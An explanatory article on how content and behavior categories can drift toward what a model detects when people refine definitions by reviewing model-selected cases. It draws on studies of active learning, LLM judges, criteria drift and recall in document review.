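# Concept drift when people refine content and behavior categories by looking at what a model retrieves

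## What does it mean to refine a category through a model's own retrievals?

Online platforms, AI developers and social scientists sort text and behavior into categories such as "hate speech", "self-harm" or "sycophancy" (an AI system's habit of telling users what they want to hear). The first definition of a category is rarely right. People or software apply it, difficult cases turn up, and people revise it. Increasingly, people find these cases by reading what a machine-learning model flags or ranks highly. They revise the definition, then retrain the model or give it the new definition as a prompt. This process, repeated, is called a refinement loop. Because the people in the loop see much of the category through the model, the category might come to fit what the model can already detect.

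OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a closely related loop. Policy experts wrote a guideline and used it to label a small golden set, a fixed collection of examples whose expert labels serve as the answer key. GPT-4 then read the guideline and labeled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts could ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguous wording in the guideline and clarify it. GPT-4 labeled the examples again, and the cycle repeated until the experts were satisfied with the policy. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours.

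According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, GPT-4 in 2023 labeled content about as well as lightly trained moderators but worse than well-trained ones in every area OpenAI tested, often by a small margin. Models have improved a great deal since then, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced open-weight models that read a developer's own policy when they classify content. Golden sets are still in use. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) uses one, curated by subject experts, to check both human moderators and language models. The 2023 workflow is still useful to examine because its steps are so explicit.

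### The category, the text and the model's rule

Suppose an expert labels a post as hate speech and GPT-4 does not. Finding out what went wrong requires distinguishing three things. The intended category is what the people responsible want the label to cover, whether or not anyone has written it down well. The written definition is the text that states the category at a given time. The model's decision rule is whatever determines in practice which items the model labels as members.

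Platforms call the written definition a policy, social scientists call it a codebook, and people who evaluate AI systems call it a rubric. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) describes codebooks as specifying category definitions and the boundaries between labels. A codebook entry for "protest" might contain a one-sentence definition, a rule about strikes, and an example on each side of the line. A rubric gives scoring instructions, such as "give 1 if the reply corrects the user's mistake and 5 if it praises the mistake". A language model that applies a rubric to other text, or to another model's behavior, is called an LLM judge. For example, *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score e-commerce conversations for problems such as bias and toxicity.

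Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) notes that a single label like "protest" could have several different written definitions. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording can alter a model's decisions on the same content, so an edit that no human reader would call a change of policy may still change the decision rule. The intended category also changes as people see more examples and revise their idea of it. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a related effect, criteria drift, in which people's grading criteria change as they grade outputs.

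The written definition of a category can differ considerably from what its developers intend. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) examines a codebook that sorts statements about European Council summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. After several rounds of training and refinement, the original study reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (a measure of agreement between coders, corrected for chance, on which 1 is perfect). Independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached about 0.43. The first team seems to have developed part of its understanding of the categories through training and discussions, without recording it in the codebook.

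A disagreement between model and expert does not by itself show that the text needs an edit. Tai and Li have a reviewer check which label the codebook supports. If it clearly supports the human label, the model erred. If it clearly supports the model's label, the human label is suspect. If it supports neither, the wording may need clarifying, or the case may need a new substantive decision because clarifying the old rule would not settle it. They reword an entry only when the same clause causes trouble in most of the cases under review. OpenAI's published steps mention one remedy, clarifying the policy. This is right for an ambiguous clause but riskier for a plain model error, since the easiest way to end the disagreement may be to write the model's reading into the policy.

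### Concept drift in the usual sense

"Concept drift" already has a settled meaning in machine learning, and it mostly concerns a different problem. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define it as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

$$P_t(X, y) \neq P_{t+1}(X, y)$$

Here $X$ stands for the features of an item and $y$ for its label. Since $P(X, y) = P(X) \times P(y \mid X)$, the change can come from either factor or both. When $P(X)$ changes, a different mix of items arrives, as when mobile phone use shifted from calls to the camera and then to mobile internet. When $P(y \mid X)$ changes, the same item should get a different label than before, as when a harmless emoji becomes a coded insult. In both cases, the usual assumption is that the world has changed while the model has stayed the same. Kleinkop and colleagues describe the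 equivalent for LLM judges, "judge drift", in which a fixed judge's verdicts come to match the intended human policy less well, for example because users have started to behave differently.

In a refinement loop, the category could change even if the traffic stayed exactly the same, because people's judgments and the category's written definition changed. Formally this is also a change in $P(y \mid X)$, as in the emoji case, so telling the two apart requires looking at where the labels came from.

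Meta's figures on prevalence, the share of items in a stream or review queue that belong to a category, provide a real example. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.10% to 0.11%, meaning that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views included some. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how reviewers labeled the samples. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta attributed to adjustments in its detection technology. A chart of these figures would not show that the two changes had different kinds of causes. Meta's explanation does not involve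 a model choosing cases for reviewers, and the retrained reviewers may simply have been more accurate. The example shows only that a change in judgment can move a published number by about half.

Research on ontologies and other formal vocabularies uses "concept drift" in a second sense, which is closer to what happens in the refinement loop. *Concept drift and how to identify it* (Wang, Schlobach and Klein, 2011) uses the term for a change in the concept itself, which may affect its label, its intension (the defining properties) or its extension (the things that fall under it). The paper's running example is the European Union, which changed its name, grew from an economic community into a political one, and went from 25 member countries to 27 between 2006 and 2007. For a category like "hate speech", drift would be hardest to notice if the label stayed the same, the written definition barely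 changed, and the extension shrank.

### Two routes from the model to the category

Teams have good reason to let a model select the cases people see, because many violations are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that self-harm content made up 0.04% of sampled user prompts at OpenAI, and hateful content involving threats made up 0.017%. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four of the first kind and one or two of the second. The team therefore used active learning, in which a model's output determines which examples humans label next. They scored a large random sample of traffic with their latest model, then used three parallel procedures to pick items for labeling: one picked at random, one picked from items with high scores, and one picked items with scores closest to 0.5, where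 the model was least certain. Active learning found up to 22 times more undesired content. The team also held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and on disagreements between annotators and auditors, and rewrote the labeling instructions in response.

Markov and colleagues' process had all the parts of a refinement loop, but they were building a classifier and did not test whether the instructions shifted toward what the model selected. The random share gave them some protection against this, but it contained very few threats because the threat rate was only 0.017%.

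The same difficulty affects recall, the share of all true members of a category that a model finds. If a stream contains 100 hateful posts and the model finds 70, its recall is 70%, but someone has to check posts the model did not flag to find the other 30. When Markov and colleagues audited their annotators, they drew ten items per category that annotators had labeled as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%, and used the second group to estimate recall. A violation that both the annotator and the model had missed could not appear in either group. Facebook (2021) acknowledged a similar limit, writing that its detection rate for hate speech "doesn't tell us what we are missing". That rate, the share of removed hate speech that its systems had detected, rose from 23.6% when the company began reporting it to over 97% by 2021.

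A model can also influence how people judge the cases they see. Even when the cases are well chosen, a person may read them differently after learning what the model concluded and why. OpenAI's 2023 workflow mostly involved this kind of influence. Experts chose the examples in the golden set, so GPT-4 could not keep a case out of it, but they could study its labels and reasoning before revising the policy. GPT-4 still had some effect on case selection because the experts concentrated on discrepancies between its labels and their own. An item that both GPT-4 and the expert got wrong would have drawn no attention. OpenAI also mentioned experiments in which models would select cases directly, by identifying potentially harmful content from a high-level description, with the findings to inform policy.

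Later systems combine the two. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) built one at Google for visual categories such as "healthy food". A language model writes search queries for borderline images, the system retrieves a batch that shares one doubtful feature, such as creamy dressing, and the user labels each image. The interface shows the classifier's label and rationale beside the user's label.

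A language model then drafts several new definitions. The system prompts the classifier with each draft, compares its classifications with the user's labels on all the images labeled so far, and keeps the draft with the highest F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that belong). The user can still edit the chosen draft by hand. But the selection method favors wordings that this classifier applies well. It also tests them only on images that the system retrieved, so a draft's score doesn't reflect how it handles a kind of healthy food that no query brought up.

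Nine people tried the system and then labeled 200 new images each. Compared with a classifier that had only the initial description, precision rose from 0.33 to 0.44 for "healthy food" and recall fell from 0.99 to 0.84. For "paid to play", a moderation category for clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards, precision rose from 0.35 to 0.57 and recall fell from 0.80 to 0.63. These results do not show that the categories shrank. Recall fell by similar amounts when participants searched for borderline images themselves, and the starting classifiers were far too broad. Participants labeled the test images only at the end, so there is no record of what they would have included at the start.

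However, one observation from the study suggests that a model's selection can be wider than what a person would think to search for, at least when the model already recognizes the category to some degree. People who searched by hand tried 7.3 queries on average and often kept returning to a single kind of ambiguity. One person, for example, kept looking for healthy food combined with fried food. The system showed its users high-carbohydrate meals, half-prepared dishes and pictures in which food was not the main subject.

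### The question

Does the category lose the cases the model cannot find, and would that be a mistake?

Let $C$ be the items the category covers and $M$ the items the model finds, so that recall is $|M \cap C| / |C|$. In the stream with 100 hateful posts, the model finds 70, so recall is 70%. If a revised definition drops 20 of the 30 posts the model missed, recall rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and prevalence falls by a fifth. Both measures improve under the new definition, even though the model has found nothing new and users see the same posts as before. The same can happen when the written definition still covers the 20 posts but its examples and its reviewers' habits stop covering them.

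Whether the loss is a mistake depends on what the 20 posts were. If they quoted slurs in order to condemn them and the first draft included them by accident, refinement should remove them, and it is a coincidence that the model missed them too. If they were coded insults that any of the experts would have called hateful on sight, losing them is a mistake. Drift toward detectability means this second kind of change, which drops or neglects cases because they are hard for the model to detect. A platform might also decide openly not to adopt prohibitions it cannot enforce. That narrows the category too, but it is a deliberate choice for which someone can be held accountable.

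A reasonable test would be to show the lost cases to the people responsible for the category, without the model's verdict, and ask whether they would exclude them even if the model found them easily. But those people have usually already seen the model's retrievals while refining the category. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), a study of how experts and lay users write criteria for AI outputs, raises the question of how much of the change in its participants' criteria was genuine and how much was a response to the particular outputs they had read. The same doubt applies to anyone asked what the category was originally meant to cover.

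## Do people's categories change while they label?

Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments on concept evolution and ways to handle it. In one, nine machine-learning experts labeled the same 200 web pages in two sessions four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that experts gave, on average, 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, with a standard deviation of 6.8%. The average expert therefore changed the label on about 37 pages.

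Some of those 37 changes were probably slips. But for six of the nine experts, the changes were significant on a chi-square test of symmetry, which is sensitive to their direction. For a yes-or-no label, let $b$ be the number of pages that went from yes to no and $c$ the number that went from no to yes. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Slips should go both ways about equally often. If an expert changed 37 labels, 19 one way and 18 the other, the statistic would be 0.03. If 27 went one way and 10 the other, it would be 7.8, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. So on a yes-or-no label, a significant result means the expert became stricter or more lenient overall. The other three experts may have changed their minds too, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in this test.

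The experiment doesn't show why the experts changed their labels or which set of labels was better. They may have learned something from the pages in the first session, or just forgotten where they had drawn the line. But the result gives a rough idea of how much change to expect regardless of the model. If a team relabels its data after a round of refinement and finds that 18% of the labels have changed, it can't assume the model was responsible.

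### Structured labeling

Concept evolution leaves old labels out of date. Suppose someone is sorting web pages into "cat" and "not cat", the running example in Amershi's talk, and labels a page about lions "not cat". Fifty pages later, they decide that lions should count as cats. In a conventional labeling tool, the lion page keeps its old label unless they remember it and go back to change it.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labeling, lets people postpone the decision or reverse it easily. They put clear cases under "definitely cat" or "definitely not cat". They put the lion page in its own group within one of the two categories, with a tag such as "lions" as a reminder of its contents, and add later lion pages to that group. Once they decide, they can move the whole group, which relabels every page in it at once. They can also split a group that turns out to contain two kinds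 of page, or merge two groups that belong together.

An assisted version recommends a group for each new page and shows similar pages. In the patent *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, these suggestions come from measures of similarity between items, including some based on the words they contain.

With structured labeling, people revised their labels significantly more often than with a conventional tool, and they labeled more consistently. They also preferred it. Because revisions and consistency increased together, people who manage annotators can't assume that frequent revision is a sign of careless work.

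However, someone can label consistently and still depart from the intended category, for example by wrongly moving every lion page out of "cat". The assisted version might make some mistakes easier to make. A coded insult shares most of its words with harmless posts, so suggestions from a word-based measure could group it with them. Tagging a group at least makes the decision visible, so another person can look at the group and object.

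*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) extended the idea to crowds of paid workers. Even a simple concept can need prohibitively long guidelines, and workers who interpret incomplete guidelines differently will disagree even when they are careful, so screening out "bad" workers doesn't solve the problem. Revolt uses the disagreements to find ambiguous items, then groups them so that their labels can be decided later.

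### Learning from hard cases

Much of this change is desirable because it corrects oversights in people's first idea of their categories. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (Bertini, 2018) describes analysts who sort customer comments or social media messages. They usually start with a loose idea of their categories and understand better how to sort the documents as they read more of them. If nobody thought about lions when defining "cat", the definition can't settle whether lions belong, and someone has to decide when the first one turns up.

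*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) describes a project that labeled machine-learning papers by whether they reported where their human-labeled training data came from. About halfway through the first round, the team revised its labeling scheme because of difficult cases. They allowed a revision only if the earlier labels would still be usable, which usually meant merging detailed answers into broader ones. For example, they had recorded whether a paper's annotators received instructions with a formal definition, with examples, or with both, and they merged these into a single answer, "instructions with formal definition or examples", so each old label could be converted directly.

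A merger like this loses detail, but it can't move a paper across a boundary unnoticed. When a revision does move a boundary, someone has to look at the old items again. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes a way to limit that work. The method first finds the old items that a new definition might affect. It relabels them automatically where the new rule can be computed from the available data, and sends the ambiguous ones to people. Those people never see an affected item that the first step missed.

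More evidence may not always improve a category. Dubova and Goldstone (2023), in *Carving joints into nature*, argue that scientists have difficulty revising their concepts in light of evidence because the concepts have already influenced the evidence. Concepts can lead scientists to exaggerate how similar a category's members are and how much they differ from everything else. Scientists also tend to measure the dimensions that their concepts treat as relevant more accurately than the rest. If the same is true of labeling, a reviewer who thinks of hate speech as a matter of slurs will look more carefully at the words than at who is speaking to whom, and so will find more evidence that slurs are what matters.

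### EvalGen and the two kinds of criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?*, by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, studied a similar process in people evaluating a language model's outputs. The researchers built a tool called EvalGen, in which GPT-4 suggests evaluation criteria in plain language and the user edits them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades some outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the check that best matches these grades. It then shows how many bad outputs the selected checks catch and how many good ones they wrongly fail.

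Nine practitioners experienced in building language-model products used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The standard task was to evaluate how well GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted and described up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets. The prompt's instructions were that the entities should appear in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia and that hashtags should not count. Seven participants started with criteria. The other two graded some outputs first and found this very useful, and some of the seven regretted skipping it.

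The researchers reported two findings under the name criteria drift. The first is that grading helps people work out their criteria. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. Another noticed that some outputs included hashtags such as "#justdoit", while others left out the symbol and listed "Nike". The participant had to decide whether the second kind was acceptable, and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

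The second finding is that some criteria depended on which outputs people had seen. Two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they marked an output as bad if even one entity wasn't. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied across outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Let $K_0$ be a person's criteria before they see any outputs, and $K(S)$ their criteria after they see a set of outputs $S$. The first finding is that people's criteria change after they see outputs, or $K(S) \neq K_0$. The second is that their later criteria depend on which outputs they saw, or $K(S) \neq K(S')$ for at least some pairs of sets $S$ and $S'$.

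Only the second finding raises the worry about detectability because, if it is true, the choice of cases has some influence on the criteria a person ends up with. For example, a reviewer who sees only open slurs might conclude that hate speech requires a slur. If only the first finding were true, any reasonably varied set of cases would lead a person to the same criteria, and a model that selected the cases could only change how quickly they got there. The second finding doesn't establish the worry, though, because the choice of cases could also widen a category, for instance if a model retrieved many near misses that the reviewer decided to include.

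The evidence for the second finding is also weaker. The researchers inferred the dependence from watching people work, rather than from giving two groups different outputs and comparing their criteria. The change from "all" to "most" may have been a correction, because the original criterion was arguably too strict. The prompt asked for well-known entities that appear in a source like Wikipedia, which has many articles about things that are not proper nouns.

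Moreover, the outputs came from the model under evaluation, and no detector had retrieved them from a larger collection. The study may therefore have observed people becoming more tolerant of a model's habits, which is a different problem from neglecting what a detector misses. That tolerance would still matter for a category such as sycophancy, because someone who has read a hundred flattering replies might start to regard mild flattery as normal.

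Two other observations in the study come closer to drift toward detectability. When EvalGen could not produce a good check for a criterion, participants sometimes deleted the criterion without complaint. They did so knowingly, and may still have cared about the quality they had stopped checking. But a colleague who received only the finished list could not tell that the criterion had existed.

In the other observation about hashtags, one participant did not want "Nike" extracted at all if it came from "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" as long as the symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character. This suited the second participant but not the first, whose criterion required knowing where in the tweet the entity had come from. The first participant noticed the mismatch and did not adopt the easier criterion.

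In a separate test, two of the researchers graded 84 outputs from a system that extracted information from transcripts of doctor–patient calls, and judged 27 of them bad. The three checks that EvalGen selected caught nine of these. A team that came to treat the checks as its definition of a bad output would miss the other 18.

The researchers doubted that the criteria would have settled if people had had more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs and a new model would bring new outputs. They compared this to teachers revising a grading rubric as they discover what students commonly get wrong. The study leaves the question open because only three of the nine participants went back to revise their criteria in a second round, though more than half were interested in doing so if they had more time.

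Later work has taken criteria drift as a starting point. Attune, the tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives scoring criteria from examples instead of asking for them in advance. It looks for what examples with the same score share and how they differ from examples with other scores. It aims for rules that together account for every input. This fits how people seem to discover their criteria, but it also makes the choice of examples more important, because the rules may not cover kinds of cases that are missing from the collection.

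*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guidelines for people who use LLM judges, recommends designing an evaluation around its goal rather than the judge's abilities. Users should first write down what they are trying to evaluate, then how their criteria represent it and where the criteria fall short. If they introduce new criteria, they should explain how they validated them. A team that followed this advice could still drop a criterion if no check for it worked, but it would have to record the gap.

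*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected human ratings of research ideas in two waves and tuned an AI idea generator to the first wave. It then tested whether the generator's ideas still earned higher ratings in the second wave after correcting for the change in the raters' standards. Without such a correction, a system can appear to have improved, or to have stopped improving, because the raters' standards changed.

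### Agile Modeling and the moving standard

The same difficulty arises when one person both defines a category and supplies the correct labels. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that turns a subjective idea such as "gourmet tuna" into an image classifier in about 24 minutes. The user starts with a few phrases, including positive ones such as "tuna sushi" and "seared tuna" and negative ones such as "canned tuna" and "tuna sandwich". The system finds the 100 images closest to each phrase and picks 100 at random from the combined results for the user to rate as positive or negative. It then trains a small classifier on the ratings.

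Five rounds of active learning follow. In each round, the classifier scores a pool of millions of images, the user rates 100 of the images the classifier is least certain about, and the system retrains the classifier. By the end, the user has rated 600 images. The only written definition of the category is the opening phrases, so if the user's idea of it changes, the change appears only in the ratings.

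Fourteen people each built a classifier for a different concept. The researchers compared these with "zero-shot" classifiers, which used only the concept's name and no rated examples. The users' classifiers scored 16% higher on a standard measure that combines precision and recall.

To test the classifiers, the researchers took images from a separate pool, divided them into ten bands by each model's score, and drew 20 images from each band. The user then rated these images too. This was sensible because only the user can say what they mean by gourmet tuna, but it limits what the test can show.

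Suppose a user starts out thinking that tuna tartare counts as gourmet tuna. The search phrases favor sushi and seared tuna, so hardly any tartare appears among the 600 images, and the user comes to associate gourmet tuna with neat slices of fish. When a tartare appears in the test, the user rates it negative. The classifier, trained on the same user's ratings, also rejects it, and the test counts this as correct. The test measures agreement with the user's final idea of the category. That is probably the right measure for someone who wants a working classifier that afternoon, but it can't show whether the user started with the same idea.

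Such a change would also affect the comparison with the zero-shot classifiers, which could not adapt to the user's new idea of the category. Part of the 16% improvement could therefore reflect that change. The study does not estimate how large that part was, which would require ratings of the same images from before and after the session.

The test could also miss part of a category because of how the researchers drew the images. Most of the concepts each made up less than 0.1% of the images, and the lowest-scoring band can be enormous. If one in a thousand images in that band belonged to the category, a draw of 20 would have about a 2% chance of including at least one. Stretcu and colleagues acknowledge that images from the small, high-scoring bands influence the results more than images from the large ones. A kind of gourmet tuna that every model scored near zero would therefore be nearly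 absent from the test, and the user would have little chance to notice that it was missing.

The study also compared the users with crowd workers, who read instructions the users had written, including difficult cases the users had noted while labeling. On the seven hardest concepts, classifiers trained on 600 ratings from the user still did better than those trained on 3,000 ratings from the crowd. The users may have learned distinctions from the images that they failed to put into words. Ordinary errors by the crowd may also account for some of the difference, as may the use of the users' own ratings as the standard.

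For one concept, the opening phrases give some record of what the user meant at the start. The user who built a classifier for stop signs had a self-driving car in mind and wanted only real signs in traffic, and listed "cartoon stop sign" and "stop sign on a poster" among the negative phrases. This category is much narrower than the words "stop sign" suggest, but the user narrowed it for a reason unrelated to what the classifier could find, and wrote down the exclusions before the classifier existed.

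## Which cases does a model's selection leave unseen?

If the cases people see can influence their criteria, it matters how a model chooses those cases. Most systems choose the items with the highest scores, the items about which the model is least certain, or the items on which several models disagree. Suppose two models score these posts for hate speech, where 1 means certainly hateful and 0 means certainly harmless (the scores are invented):

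| Post | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| An open slur aimed at another user | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A news report that quotes a slur | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| A comparison of immigrants to vermin, with no slur | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| A coded insult made of ordinary words | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Three ways of choosing posts for review all miss the coded insult. Reading model A's top-scoring posts turns up the open slur, reading the posts scored closest to 0.5 turns up the news report, and reading disagreements turns up the comparison to vermin.

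### Highest score

In continuous active learning, people keep reviewing the documents a classifier scores highest, and the classifier keeps learning from their labels. Lawyers use this method to find the documents relevant to a lawsuit. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that starts from a single relevant document. The program adds 100 random documents, provisionally labels them irrelevant, and trains a classifier on the words in all 101. A person reviews the document with the highest score, and the program adds that label to the training set. It then draws 100 new random documents, retrains, and selects the next batch for review. The batches grow by about a tenth each round.

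Each label can change which documents score highly next. If a reviewer flags a post that contains both a slur and a coded insult, the classifier gives some weight to the words of the insult, and posts with only the insult may rank higher. Kinds of posts with no such link to the known ones stay near the bottom. A reviewer who read the whole list would still find them, so in practice this method misses whatever ranks below the point where the reviewer stops.

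Sometimes the program found almost nothing beyond its starting document. Cormack and Grossman argue that such failures are easy to notice because each batch contains hardly anything relevant. A missing kind of document would be harder to notice in a search that was otherwise going well, since relevant documents would keep arriving.

### Greatest uncertainty

When a category has two labels, a common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If $p$ is the model's probability that an item belongs, the entropy is

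$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is 0.5. Under model A, the news report has an entropy of almost 1, so it goes to a reviewer. The open slur and the coded insult both have an entropy of 0.19, because their probabilities, 0.97 and 0.03, are equally far from 0.5. A confident mistake is therefore as unlikely to be selected as an equally confident correct answer.

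*Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) explains why this method has trouble with rare kinds of case. A standard classifier cannot be uncertain about a class it has never observed. The paper's example is the word "bass", which in online text refers to music far more often than to fish. A classifier that has seen only the musical sense has no basis for being uncertain about a sentence on fishing, so the labeling budget can run out before the method selects an example of the fish sense.

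The coded insult differs slightly from this example because it belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, "hateful", but looks like members of another class. The result is much the same, since the classifier learned from labeled posts that ordinary words indicate a harmless post. An unfamiliar item can still score near 0.5 by chance. The argument applies less directly to a large language model given a written policy than to a classifier trained from scratch, because the language model's training text included a great many insults.

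Selecting the documents a model is least certain about may not be the best choice for rare categories. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier research in which selecting the highest-scoring documents worked better when relevant documents were rare, and selecting uncertain ones worked better when relevant documents were common.

### Disagreement between models

Here several models label the same items, and people review the items whose labels differ. This works better when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each find 70 of the 100 hateful posts in the stream. If their misses are independent, they will disagree on about 42 of those posts and both miss about nine. A reviewer who reads every disagreement will then see most of the posts that at least one model missed.

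If the two models miss exactly the same 30 posts, they don't disagree on any of them, so the reviewer sees none. Anyone who took the models' agreement as a sign of accuracy would also be reassured by it.

### One known example and a thousand labels

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical example of how much difference a single known case can make. Every item is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the members of the category fill one unbroken interval. A learner can request the label of any point. The goal is to find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the line.

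Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the interval is slightly longer than that. The learner can't do much better than trying points about 0.001 apart until it gets a "yes", because each "no" rules out only the intervals that contain that point, and nothing distinguishes the untested stretches from one another. This takes about 1,000 labels in the worst case, and the number grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. If the learner instead answered "no" everywhere, it would be wrong on little more than a thousandth of the line, but its recall would be zero.

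Now suppose the learner already knows that the point 0.4372 belongs to the category. The left end of the interval must then lie between 0 and 0.4372. The learner queries the midpoint of that range, and either answer rules out half of it. Ten such queries locate the left end to within 0.0005, and eleven locate the right end to the same precision, for a total of 21 labels. The number of labels now grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the category were a thousand times rarer, the learner would need about 20 more labels, while a learner without the known example could need 999,000 more.

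Real categories can be even rarer than the interval in this example, as the 0.04% of OpenAI's sampled prompts that involved self-harm shows.

A category made of several separate intervals is closer to the coded insult. Suppose that open slurs lie between 0.200 and 0.210 on the line and coded insults between 0.700 and 0.701. The learner has found the slurs and assumes that the category is a single interval. Let $V$ be the set of rules that still fit every label so far. Beygelzimer and colleagues define the region of disagreement as the points on which at least two of these rules differ:

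$$\mathrm{Dis}(V) = \{x : h(x) \neq h'(x) \text{ for some } h, h' \in V\}$$

Every rule in $V$ includes the known slur and stops near 0.200 and 0.210, so all of them exclude 0.7005. A learner that queries only points in the region of disagreement will locate the edges of "open slur" more and more precisely, but will never query a coded insult.

A stuck model needs a counterexample, an item that every remaining rule classifies wrongly. A person can supply one by searching, or by spotting clear hate speech that the filter missed. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' method, a category of $k$ intervals takes at most about $k + \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ searches. Most of the remaining work is ordinary labeling.

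The example is a worst case, because knowing where one interval is doesn't help find the next. Real posts share words, authors and targets, so a classifier that has learned one kind of hate speech may well detect another.

### Missed clusters

When relevant news stories form several separate clusters, active learning can miss whole clusters. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) call this the missed cluster effect in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*. It happens because active learning quickly settles on the boundary of a classifier from one of the first rounds, then refines that boundary. In a Reuters collection, about a third of the relevant stories belonged to missed clusters after 100 rounds.

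In one experiment, researchers ran 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling for each of 43 Reuters categories, starting from five relevant and five irrelevant stories. For the category GVIO, the resulting classifier reached 54% recall. A classifier trained on all the available labels reached 77%, so this kind of classifier could learn to find the additional stories. Selection may not account for the whole gap, though, because the second classifier also had far more labels. With only as many randomly chosen labels as the first classifier had, recall might have been even lower than 54%.

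The classifiers were usually right about the stories they flagged. Precision was 83% for GVIO. For another category, it was 87%, but recall was 5%. Someone who read only the flagged stories would find few errors and might conclude that the classifier captured the category well.

In a well-known study by Blair and Maron, which Cormack and Grossman recount, lawyers and paralegals searched a document collection for 51 requests and continued until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found about 20%. Roughly 80% of what they retrieved was relevant, so the results looked good. They wrote their own search queries, so a model didn't cause the shortfall, but the study suggests that people are poor judges of what a search has left out.

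Velipasaoglu and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no outside knowledge. After 50 rounds, their program picks ten words characteristic of the stories labeled so far, and from then on it selects only stories containing at least one of those words. For GVIO, relevant stories were about 15 times as common in this subset as among unlabeled stories in general, and the classifier had been missing most of them. Recall rose by 28%, to roughly 69%.

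Recall rose by an average of 5.1% across all 43 categories. The gain came mostly from medium-sized categories, which each made up between 0.04% and 4.3% of the stories, and the smallest categories did not improve. OpenAI's self-harm prompts would be at the bottom of that range, and its threatening hateful prompts, at 0.017%, would fall below it.

### Recall for each part of a topic

If one side's software in a lawsuit finds 80% of the relevant documents, the other side may suspect that the missing 20% are all of one kind. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested this by simulation, using topics with several facets and measuring recall on each facet separately. Continuous active learning reached high recall on every facet, as well as on the topic as a whole.

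The simulations used a toolkit from their 2014 paper, *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, which compared methods on eight legal review tasks. The toolkit simulates the human reviewer by looking up a document's existing label when a real reviewer would have read the document.

A later test used 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's years as governor of Florida (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017, *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*). It covered 34 topics, such as bottled water, slot machines and the voting rights of felons. Assessors sorted the relevant emails on each topic into folders by aspect, making 348 folders in all. At the point where Cormack and Grossman's program would have recommended stopping, its average recall was 94.5% over topics and 94.6% over folders.

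The program also did not leave emails from small folders until last. When it had retrieved as many emails as there were relevant ones, its recall was 68% by topic and 67% by folder. Two commercial teams whose staff took part in the searching had recall of about 74% by topic and between 71% and 74% by folder.

These results are strong, but an average can hide a few bad failures. The program could have averaged 94.6% over 348 folders even if it found nothing in 18 of them, as long as it found nearly everything in the rest. There is no sign in the results that this happened.

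Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, ran a similar test on material much closer to a safety category. The data were 1,676 social media posts containing microaggressions, such as "Did you get this job because you're pregnant?", and 2,000 other posts. A statistical program sorted the microaggression posts into 100 topics based on their wording. A classifier then found 81% of these posts, including at least one from every topic. The 318 it missed covered 93 of the topics. Roitblat also simulated continuous active learning, stopping at the same recall, and it too found posts from all 100 topics.

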